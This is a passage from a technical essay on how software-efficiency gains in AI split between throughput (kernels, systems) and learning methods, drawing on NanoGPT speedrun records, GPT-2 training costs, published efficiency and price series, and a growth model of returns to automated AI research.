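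Memory limits how many users a chip can serve at once, because the chip has to keep a working record of each conversation. Kwon and colleagues (2023) found that serving systems wasted much of this space. Their program, vLLM, stores the records in small blocks, which raised throughput by a factor of two to four at the same response time. Leviathan and colleagues (2023) used speculative decoding to generate text two to three times faster for single users. The two methods partly rely on the same idle capacity, so their gains don't simply multiply.

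DeepSeek's well-optimized service still had considerable room for higher throughput. The company reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips generated about 14,800 tokens per second. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that is 14 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, compared with about 33 percent for training the same model. Reaching the peak would be a sevenfold gain, but that is out of reach because larger batches do not save time on reading the conversation records. Still, the ceiling on gains for training is probably too low for the supply of AI researchers.

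### The NanoGPT speedrun, record by record

Throughput gains can be fully separated from learning-method gains in the speedrun because the hardware and the target stay the same. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28 on a fixed set of web pages. They may not change the training data. The baseline, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By October 2025, 40 further records had cut the time to 2.345 minutes.

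Jordan and colleagues' log gives a time and a short description for each record. The table classes a record as kernels and systems if its description covers only faster code, communication or number formats, and as learning method if it covers only the model, the optimizer or the training schedule. Records that combine the two have their own row. The multipliers exclude a 3 percent slowdown from new timing rules and a software update, so the total is 19.7 rather than 19.2 (45/2.345).

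| Kind of change | Records | Log points | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and systems | 6, 7, 10, 22–25, 27, 36, 37 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| Learning method | the other 20 | 1.50 | 4.49 |
| Both | 5, 12, 15, 16, 19, 20, 29, 32, 33, 40 | 1.12 | 3.06 |
| All | 2–41 | 2.98 | 19.7 |

Clear throughput gains make up 12 percent of the total in log points, and clear learning-method gains make up half. The mixed row is large mainly because of two records. Record 5 padded the embedding table to a size that suits the chip, but it also changed the activation function and the starting values of the parameters, and the time fell from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. Record 12 replaced ordinary attention over 1,024 tokens with a sparser pattern over 64,000, which reduced the time by 30 percent. That method needed a fast kernel, which a new software library called FlexAttention provided. Throughput contributed a factor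 of between 1.43 and 4.4, depending on how one treats the mixed records.

The amount of training text narrows this range. The baseline used 10 billion tokens and record 41 used 0.73 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction. The remaining speedup, a factor of about 1.4, came from less time per token, which reflects both faster code and fewer operations per token. Contestants had removed some layers and shortened the reach of attention, so operations per token probably fell. If so, the net throughput gain was below 1.4, and most of the mixed gains came from learning methods.

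Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations in each record and found that everything other than fewer operations contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup over the whole contest until early 2026. This need not contradict the 1.43 in the table, because new learning methods can slow the chips down, and engineers then recover the lost speed. Record 6, for example, distributed the extra work that Muon had introduced three records earlier, which cut the time by 14 percent. A tally of records counts this as a throughput gain, whereas a comparison of the first and last programs measures only the net effect.

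The small net gain is also expected, given the ceiling on throughput. Using the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 45-minute baseline already ran at about 35 percent utilization, so faster code could have sped it up at most 2.9-fold at 16 bits. Learning methods had far more room to improve.

Throughput has become more important over time. Gains clearly due to throughput made up 10 percent of the log gain up to record 21 and 29 percent from record 22 to record 41. The record time had stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and many of the later gains were small savings in communication. In an April study of the first 77 records, METR (2026) also found more work on kernels and optimizers in the later ones. By then the record time was down to 1.43 minutes.

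The split between throughput and learning-method gains may be different for large models. A 124-million-parameter model fits easily on one chip, so the contest omits most of the difficulty of spreading a model across thousands of chips. Some learning methods in the contest will not work at larger scale. The contest also fixes the training data, which rules out learning-method gains from better data.

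### The 700-fold fall in GPT-2 training time

Cunningham and colleagues say algorithmic progress cut GPT-2 training time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but they cite no source. The figure almost certainly comes from their co-author Parker Whitfill, whose estimate of 707-fold appears in a footnote of METR's April study. METR describes it as the total speed-up on fixed hardware, which excludes faster chips but includes throughput gains such as 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention.

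The contribution of throughput gains has to be estimated indirectly. According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach both found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. Dividing the total gain of 707-fold by this range leaves 17-fold to 26-fold. If that remainder were all throughput, throughput would account for about half of the total gain in log points.

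Better use of data probably explains most of this remainder. Gundlach's annual rate holds data constant, and he estimates separately that avoiding repeated passes, choosing the right amount of text and filtering it better gave about another tenfold gain for the smallest GPT-2. He estimates a 2.25-fold gain from throughput between 2019 and 2024. Multiplying the data and throughput gains by the 31-fold gain within the speedrun gives 698, almost exactly Whitfill's total. By this calculation, throughput contributed about 2.5-fold, including the 1.1-fold from the speedrun, or 14 percent of the total in log points.

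The close match is partly luck. Gundlach calculated the 2.25 as a residual. He took the $50,000 cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and divided it by the fall in the price of computing, the reduction in operations and the $672 cost of Karpathy's 2024 replication. He warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. For the H100's peak speed, he uses 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is the 8-bit peak. With the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, the price of computing would have fallen only half as much and the residual would double to 4.5. Throughput would then account for about 1.6 of the 6.6 log points, although the components would multiply to about 1,400 instead of 700.

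Subtracting 0.9 to 1.6 log points from the 700-fold figure lowers its annual growth from 0.94 log points to between 0.71 and 0.81. Anyone who divides the 700-fold figure by an effort series covering only machine-learning researchers should make this correction or add the systems engineers to the series.

Willison (2026) quotes a similar number, Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73, but this one includes the effect of cheaper chips. The original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, and the new one used eight H100s for 3.04 hours. The computing capacity occupied, measured as hours multiplied by the hardware's peak 16-bit speed, fell about 94-fold, and cheaper capacity accounts for the other factor of 6. The 94-fold software gain still mixes throughput with learning methods. It amounts to 0.65 log points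 a year, well below the 0.94 from Whitfill's estimate, in part because Karpathy trained to a score on 22 tests and not to a fixed loss.

### Gains that AI systems have found

If AI systems were much better at improving throughput than learning methods, or the reverse, the past mix of the two would be a poor guide to a future with automated research. AI systems could well be especially good at improving kernels, because a program can test within seconds whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

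AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini models write and test programs, is the best-known example. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by 23 percent, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These two numbers imply how much of the training time the kernel took:

share × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so share = 5.3%

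Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent. An efficiency series based on the kernel's own speed would show a gain of 0.21 log points, about twenty times the 0.01 gain in training speed.

In the speedrun, AI systems have contributed both throughput and learning-method gains. METR's April study lists four records that name an AI agent alongside a human. Locus, from the company Intology, fused a kernel, and Aster improved how a kernel reads memory. Station changed the learning rate and the order of training examples, and also found a setting that the compiled code had silently ignored for months. A system from Hiverge AI improved both communication between chips and the model's skip connections. Four records are too few to show a tendency, especially since nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed or how much the human partners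 directed the work.

METR (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Expenditure horizon*, published in July. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, per 1 percent of training time saved.

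Six models then worked alone from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments. METR retimed the results many times to remove lucky runs. After that, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, showed no improvement. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 saved the most time, about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1 percent.

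METR published the main changes these two made, with rough estimates of the time each change saved and the opinion of the contest's maintainer. The table also classifies each change by the test from the start of this section, and omits one that had no effect on speed.

| Model | Change | Time saved | Kind | Maintainer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter, rebalanced training schedule | 0.6–0.8% | learning method | good |
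| Opus 4.8 | Shorter reach of attention in the last stage | 0.6% | learning method | less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the schedule's end until the target is reached | 0.55% | learning method | reject |
| Opus 4.8 | Wider attention in the final extension | 0.1% | learning method | less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's recent weights | 0.5% | learning method | good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network close to the target | 0.5% | learning method | reject |
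| GPT-5.5 | Faster data loading | 0.4% | throughput | good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing small parameters in the last 40 steps | 0.1–0.2% | both | less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Longer final phase at the lowest learning rate | 0.1% | learning method | less general |

Only the faster data loading, the maintainer's favorite change, is a clear throughput gain, and it accounts for about a ninth of the estimated savings. Most of the rest was tuning, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered less useful for other models. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own agents on the speedrun, likewise found them very good at searching through optimizers and settings but weak at coming up with new ideas. These results don't support the expectation that AI would mainly speed up kernels, though people and earlier agents had already improved the kernels a great deal by record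 78.

The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120 if people can save 1 percent for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if the same saving costs them $10,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' spending, and METR thinks a better setup would lower the cost but would not help agents find many more improvements. Other systems have gone further. According to a June post by Yiping Wang in Backlist (2026), work by the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a saving of 3 percent.

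## What the published efficiency series count

Estimating r requires a growth rate of software efficiency for the numerator, and almost everyone takes it from someone else's published series. Some of these series count arithmetic operations, others measure running time, and others track prices. A faster kernel leaves the operation count unchanged but shortens the running time and usually lowers the price. The unit therefore determines whether a series includes throughput gains, though publishers tend to call the measured gains algorithmic progress either way.

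Many of the series are expressed as halving times, the number of months in which the resources needed for a fixed level of performance fall by half. Dividing 8.3 by that number gives log points per year.

### Operation counts for images and text

The OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown published an early series in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had done unusually well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown calculated how many operations later networks needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed, so chip speed did not affect the count. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which is a halving every 16 months, or 0.52 log points a year.

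*Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to results from many networks to separate the contributions of computing power, data and algorithms. It estimates a halving time of 9 months (95 percent interval 4 to 25 months), or 0.92 log points a year (0.33 to 2.08). The two results need not conflict, because AlexNet's accuracy soon became an easy target, and the computing power needed to reach easy targets may fall more slowly than that needed for hard ones. Both series are now mainly of historical interest, although the 9-month figure still has a sixth of the weight in Tadepalli's average.

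The most important series for r is about text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They modelled a network's ability to predict text as a function of its parameter count and the amount of text it trained on, and assumed that models' efficiency in using both grew at a constant rate. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3), a decline of 0.99 log points a year (0.58 to 1.85).

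The series exclude throughput because their inputs are parameters and text. A training run that kept its chips 20 percent busy counts the same as one that kept them 45 percent busy. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also makes no difference to the count, since an operation counts as one operation at any precision.

People usually quote this result as a tripling each year, but a halving time of 8.4 months is a factor of 2.69 per year. The rounding is harmless in most uses, but not near a threshold. With the unrounded log growth rate of 0.99 per year, the r of exactly 1 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would be 0.90.

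Rounding is a small problem next to the statistical ones. After recalculating the same series on updated data, Epoch AI now gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The method behind such estimates can also introduce errors that no interval reflects. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay and led the 2024 work, concedes that one of his papers assumed software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best methods, the model can't separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

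Experiments have also failed to find enough individual innovations to explain the total gain. Taken at face value, the 2024 series implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold. Much of the rest comes from innovations whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. Throughput cannot explain any of the missing factor, because the 22,000 is a ratio of operation counts.

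### Later estimates that include post-training

The 2024 series covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also put a lot of work into post-training, which teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Two newer methods capture some of the gains from post-training by measuring what models can do instead of how well they predict text.

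Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. They assume that it depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a given percentage increase in that product always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, then:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon / γ) − growth of training compute

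The exponent γ (gamma) describes how the horizon responds to more compute when the software is held constant. The estimate of about 0.45 comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. At that value, training with ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The resulting growth in efficiency is 1.27 log points a year (interval 0.67 to 3.61), or about 3.5-fold.

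The interval is wide partly because the formula subtracts one large number from another. With rounder inputs, a horizon that doubles every seven months and compute that grows 4.5-fold a year, the formula gives 2.62 − 1.50, or about 1.1. The result changes to 0.87 if γ is 0.50 and to 1.47 if γ is 0.40. Two model families are not much evidence for a parameter that affects the result this much, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying it to other models.

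Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a more general measure of capability. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. They therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this equation to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

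Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The equation does not include dates or compute. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Converting this to efficiency requires a comparison with training compute. According to Tadepalli, the decomposition by Ho and colleagues attributes 0.27 units of yearly progress to compute and 0.30 to software. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log points, each log point corresponds to 0.18 units of progress. The 0.30 units from software then correspond to 1.67 log points, a factor of 5.3. This rough calculation is close to Ho and colleagues' main estimate of sixfold a year. Two other methods applied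 to the same kind of data gave tenfold and twentyfold, so the choice of method alone can raise the numerator from 1.79 to 3.00 log points.

The tenfold figure comes from direct comparisons between models of similar capability, and such comparisons can be extremely noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold reduction becomes a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

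Anson Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, that training as a whole becomes ten times more efficient each year, is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. The essay checks it against the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, over which tenfold yearly gains would compound to about a millionfold. Better architecture alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large, and the essay suggests that better data explains much of it. A narrower comparison implies smaller gains of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge.

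Distillation can inflate all of these later estimates if they leave out the compute used to train the original large model. DistilBERT, distilled from the language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train, which would look like a 33-fold gain.

Longer reasoning has a similar effect. On the benchmark scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, a much larger model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. The small model reaches its score by writing many more tokens per question, which reduces the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run at once. Measuring only training compute leaves out those extra tokens, so the result looks like a large software gain.

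Cunningham and colleagues list the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates as covering "the entire stack", meaning pretraining and post-training together. Both estimates measure compute in operations, so they exclude kernels and other systems software. Their coverage of post-training is also partial, because little public data exists on post-training compute, and Epoch AI classifies the 3.5-fold estimate as mostly about pretraining.

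Throughput gains can still enter an operation count by accident. When a laboratory does not disclose a model's size, analysts can estimate its training operations by multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization. If they assume 30 percent utilization and the true figure is 40 percent, they will count a quarter too few operations and overstate the software's efficiency by a factor of 1.33. A constant error would not affect the growth rate, but if true utilization rises while the assumption stays the same, gains from better kernels will appear in the series as gains from better learning methods.

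### Running time in older software

Researchers in other fields of computing usually measure how long a program takes to run, so their results include any time saved by better code. Examples include the efficiency series for the chess program Stockfish and the 700-fold fall in GPT-2 training time.

Linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from the start and end of that period. Software made them about nine times faster on average, and hardware made them about 20 times faster. For the harder version of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, software contributed a factor of about 50. Spread over 20 years, the software gains are only 0.11 and 0.20 log points a year.

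Both figures combine better mathematics with better programming, such as arranging data so that the processor waits less for memory. Both are also average speed-ups, so they leave out any problem that one of the programs never finished. Koch and colleagues point out that the old programs could not solve many problems that now take seconds.

SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Work on r uses a rate of one doubling in their efficiency every two years, or 0.35 log points a year. Nobody measured that rate directly; it is derived from an experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran modern solvers on a 20-year-old computer and 20-year-old solvers on a modern one, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Turning that result into a rate requires an assumption about how fast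 hardware improved, which is taken from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

A thousandfold increase in transistors over 20 years speeds up a solver by much less than a thousandfold, because much of the increase went into extra processor cores that a step-by-step search can't easily use. Koch and colleagues found only a 20-fold hardware gain for their solvers over almost the same period. If the hardware gain for SAT solvers was similar and software matched it, software efficiency grew by 0.15 log points a year and doubled every 4.6 years. An r based on the Moore's law figure of 0.35 would then be 2.3 times too high. The experiment gives a lower bound on the contribution of algorithms, so the true rate could be higher than 0.15, but it gives no particular support to 0.35.

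### Prices

Price series measure the cost of running a model, which is a closer guide than training compute to how many AI researchers each chip can run. But prices also reflect many things besides software. In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of matching a given model's score on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across benchmarks and score levels, the falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, or 2.2 to 6.8 log points. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue.

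These are prices per token, which can mislead when models differ in how many tokens they use. A reasoning model that costs half as much per token but uses five times as many tokens costs two and a half times as much per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating the cost of running an entire benchmark, counting every token each model used. Its data runs from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

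Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate the part due to algorithms. The price of an answer has four components:

price = markup × (chip cost per hour / peak operations per hour) × (1 / utilization) × operations per answer

To remove changes in the markup, they first used only open-weight models. Any company can download and serve these models, so competition should keep prices near cost. This lowered the rate on the science questions to 4.6-fold a year. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left 3.22-fold a year, or 1.17 log points. The result for mathematics was nearly the same, at 3.28-fold.

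Neither step adjusts for utilization. If better serving software lets a chip answer twice as many questions per hour, the price halves but the hardware series does not change, so the remainder includes the whole gain. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but they calculate the product of that reduction and the throughput gain. For example, if utilization in serving rose from 10 to 14 percent in a year, throughput would account for 0.34 of the 1.17 log points, and operations per answer would have fallen only 2.3-fold.

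The hardware step also seems to contain an error. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume the cost of a fixed level of hardware performance falls by 30 percent a year. But in the Epoch AI series they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, which lowers the cost by only 23 percent. Dividing by 1.30 instead leaves a remainder of 3.54-fold a year, or 1.26 log points. Using this in Tadepalli's average would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.12.

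Even with the right divisor, the choice of hardware series is doubtful. Epoch AI built this one from the launch prices of eight-chip servers, adjusted for inflation, but a company that serves open models may rent older chips at prices that change every month. If the cost of computing halved each year over this period, the remaining factor for software would be 2.3, or 0.83 log points. Serving speed also depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory. If memory speed per dollar improves more slowly than peak operations per dollar, the adjustment removes too much.

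The choice of models matters more than any of this. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value for money, the hardware-adjusted cost of a fixed score on the science questions rose by about 18 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to developers who optimized for other things, such as speed. The trend also depends heavily on the required score. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores and 1.7-fold at the lowest. The threefold annual rate therefore averages over very different trends, and it is estimated from only 35 price observations, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

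Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate study of energy use as support for their rate. That study reports 3.1-fold gains from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that is the total for two years, it amounts to 1.76-fold a year, or 0.57 log points, which is about half their rate.

### Counting a number format twice

A switch to a smaller number format can appear in both a hardware series and a software series, because the chip needs circuits for the smaller format and the developer has to make training or inference work with less precise numbers. For example, moving from Nvidia's A100 chip with 16-bit numbers to the later H100 with 8-bit numbers raises peak speed from 312 to 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 6.3-fold. The better chip accounts for a factor of about 3.2, measured at 16 bits, and the smaller format accounts for a factor of 2.

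A hardware series that uses each chip's fastest format counts the whole 6.3-fold gain as hardware progress. An analyst who times the same training run on an H100 in both formats finds up to a twofold gain and counts it as software progress. Multiplying the two gives a gain of up to 12.7-fold, double the real improvement.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) measures every chip at 32-bit precision and warns that modern training usually runs faster at lower precision. Between Nvidia's P100 (2016) and H100 (2022), 32-bit speed rose about 6-fold, while 16-bit speed rose about 47-fold. Dividing falling AI prices by a 32-bit hardware series would therefore assign the difference, 0.33 log points a year, to software. If the software series counts operations instead, neither series includes the gain.

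A newer Epoch AI series avoids part of the problem by measuring bit-operations per second per dollar, which weights each operation by the length of its numbers. A chip that runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed gets the same rating in both formats. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. The series excludes any advantage from using shorter numbers, so researchers can count it once, as a software gain.

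An estimate of r assumes a fixed stock of chips, so a gain counts as software only if it needs no new ones. Switching to 8-bit numbers is a software gain if the laboratory's chips already have the circuits for it, and a hardware gain if the laboratory has to buy new chips first. Most of the historical gains from smaller number formats came with new hardware, so they are a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve without new chips.

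### Which series the estimates of r rely on

Several of the best-known rates are close together but measure different things. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three, with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure counts training operations, and the 7½-month figure is the adjusted price series, which includes serving software. The 6-month figure is a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who includes more efficient hardware use among the sources of such gains. The three rates could agree only because their differences happen to offset each other.

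Most language-model estimates of r use the operation counts. Cunningham and colleagues take their numerator from the 2024 series on 231 models. Epoch AI, citing Eth and Davidson, reports that published estimates of r rely on the same threefold figure, and Tadepalli describes the inputs to Eth and Davidson's work and to a related paper by Davidson and Houlden as pretraining efficiency. These estimates all leave throughput out of the numerator, unlike Tadepalli's own, which gives half its weight to prices. Replacing the threefold figure with the newer tenfold one would raise r but still leave throughput out, because the tenfold figure also refers to training operations.

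The table puts the series on a common scale. Ranges in brackets are the published intervals, converted to log points.

| Series | Unit | Log points per year | Throughput included | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | training operations | 0.52 | no | architecture and training methods |
| Images, model fitted to many networks | training operations | 0.92 (0.33–2.08) | no | architecture and training methods |
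| Text prediction, 231 models, 2012–2023 | training operations | 0.99 (0.58–1.85) | no | better data |
| Time horizon method | training operations | 1.27 (0.67–3.61) | only by accident | better data, some post-training |
| Capability scale, three methods | training operations | 1.79, 2.30 or 3.00 | only by accident | some post-training, distillation, longer reasoning |
| Best guess for all training, 2026 | training operations | 2.30 (0.69–3.91) | no | better data, post-training |
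| GPT-2 training, 2019–2026 | time on fixed hardware | 0.94 | yes | better data |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | running time | 0.11 | yes | better mathematics |
| The same with whole numbers | running time | 0.20 | yes | better mathematics |
| SAT solvers | running time, inferred | 0.35 | yes | rate borrowed from Moore's law |
| Token prices at a fixed score | price | 2.2–6.8 | yes | hardware, markups, distillation |
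| Benchmark cost, open models, hardware removed | price | 1.17, or 1.26 with the divisor corrected | yes | distillation, remaining markups |

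## How mixing the two moves the estimate

Some of the published series count throughput gains and others leave them out, which changes r by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let U stand for throughput and M for learning methods, measured as the inverse of the operations needed to reach a fixed performance. Software efficiency is the product of the two:

A = U × M

Each factor has its own law of motion, with its own exponents:

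growth rate of U = θ_U · U^(−β_U) · E_U^(λ_U)

growth rate of M = θ_M · M^(−β_M) · E_M^(λ_M)

Here E_U is the effort that goes into kernels and systems, and E_M is the effort that goes into learning methods. If laboratories always divide their total effort E in the same proportions, E_U and E_M grow at the same rate as E. Under balanced growth, U then grows r_U times as fast as effort and M grows r_M times as fast, where r_U is λ_U/β_U and r_M is λ_M/β_M. Their log growth rates add, so:

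measured r = (growth rate of U + growth rate of M) / (growth rate of E) = r_U + r_M

Under balanced growth, the share of effort a laboratory puts into kernels doesn't affect the rate at which its code improves, though a laboratory that puts in a tenth will have slower code than one that puts in a third.

Suppose effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, which is Tadepalli's figure for research staff, while throughput grows by an assumed 0.3 and learning methods by an assumed 0.7. Then r_U is 0.35 and r_M is 0.81. An analyst who measures chip-hours on fixed hardware estimates returns of 1.16, while one who counts operations estimates 0.81.

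If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the larger number is the right comparison with 1, provided that both kinds of gain raise AI labour one for one and neither has a limit. Doubling cumulative effort yields 0.35 doublings of throughput and 0.81 doublings of M. Together they increase AI labour by 1.16 doublings, and because this is more than one doubling, progress speeds up. Neither kind of research could achieve this alone, but each also benefits from the AI researchers that the other adds.

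### A ceiling on throughput

From a utilization of 40 percent, throughput can rise by at most 0.92 log points, so at 0.3 log points a year it reaches its limit in about three years. After that, effort grows only as fast as M does, and r_M alone is the value to compare with one. The mixed estimate of 1.16 accurately describes the past, but progress slows in the long run.

The table compares three forecasts for the example. AI takes over all research at the start, when efficiency is growing at its historical rate, and λ is 0.5 for both factors.

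| Forecast | Efficiency gain after two years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors grow without limit | 8.6-fold | 470-fold | 30 million-fold |
| Throughput stops at 2.5 times its initial level | 8.6-fold | 120-fold | 2,400-fold |
| Learning methods only | 3.7-fold | 19-fold | 170-fold |

In the middle row, growth rises from 1.00 to 1.24 log points a year until throughput reaches its ceiling after two years and nine months. Growth then drops immediately to 0.87 and declines to about 0.5 by the tenth year. Extrapolation from the mixed estimate is exactly right after two years, almost four times too high after five, and useless after ten.

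In a real laboratory the change would be more gradual, because kernels get harder to improve as they approach the limit. The timing also depends on how far utilization can still rise. If the practical limit is 60 percent, growth of 0.3 a year reaches it in 16 months. A laboratory serving a model at 14 percent of peak speed, as DeepSeek did, could continue at that rate for at most six and a half years. Once utilization reaches its limit, the laboratory can move its kernel engineers to learning methods. If they made up 30 percent of the research effort, this would cause a one-time increase of about 20 percent in the growth rate of M, without changing r_M.

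### What an operation count leaves out

An estimate based on operation counts has the opposite problem. It gives returns of 0.81 from the start, so it misses the first years, when throughput is still improving and the returns are 1.16. The bottom row of the table shows the resulting forecast, which is too low by a factor of 6.5 after five years. Throughput accounts for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the extra AI researchers that faster code made available, who found better learning methods sooner. By the tenth year, the forecast is too low by a factor of 14. A gain with a ceiling can therefore have a lasting effect on the level of efficiency even if it doesn't affect whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

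The size of the error depends on throughput's share of the total log gain. If that share is k, an estimate based on operation counts equals (1 − k) times the full value of r. Throughput contributed 14 percent of the fall in GPT-2 training time by one calculation and about 24 percent by another. At those shares, the full value exceeds one if the operation-based estimate is above 0.86 or 0.76, respectively. These figures come from small models, and the share could be larger or smaller for frontier models.

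### Gains that count for more or less than one

The sum is the right quantity only if a doubling of throughput and a doubling of M add equally to AI labour. They may not, because a faster training kernel adds no AI researchers to the inference chips, while a better learning method can also make each researcher more capable. Suppose research labour rises in proportion to U^a · M^b. Progress then speeds up if:

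a · r_U + b · r_M > 1

Multiplying both sides by the growth rate of effort gives a version that needs no separate estimates of r:

a × (growth rate of U) + b × (growth rate of M) > growth rate of E

In the example, progress speeds up if 0.3a + 0.7b > 0.86. With both weights at one, the left side is 1.00, which meets the condition. If only half of the throughput growth reaches the inference chips, a is 0.5 and, with b still at one, the left side falls to 0.85, just below the threshold. If none of it does, a is zero and b would have to exceed 1.23. If a is one, b only has to exceed 0.8. The single conversion exponent κ introduced earlier gives the right answer for a mixed series only when a and b are equal.

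The weights may also change as the number of AI researchers grows. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the standard law allows research to go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps can't begin until others are finished. Trammell therefore limits effective effort to whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the techniques for dividing up and recombining the work.

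These techniques improve too. If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual threshold holds. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an r below one still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above one no longer guarantees one.

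Trammell's limit would reduce the value of inference kernels more than that of faster training code, because faster training code shortens each experiment, which extra researchers cannot do.

### Costs that add instead of multiplying

Throughput and learning methods multiply because each applies to the whole computation. Many improvements apply to only one part of it. If a training run consists of two necessary processes with separate costs, total efficiency follows from adding the costs:

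1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

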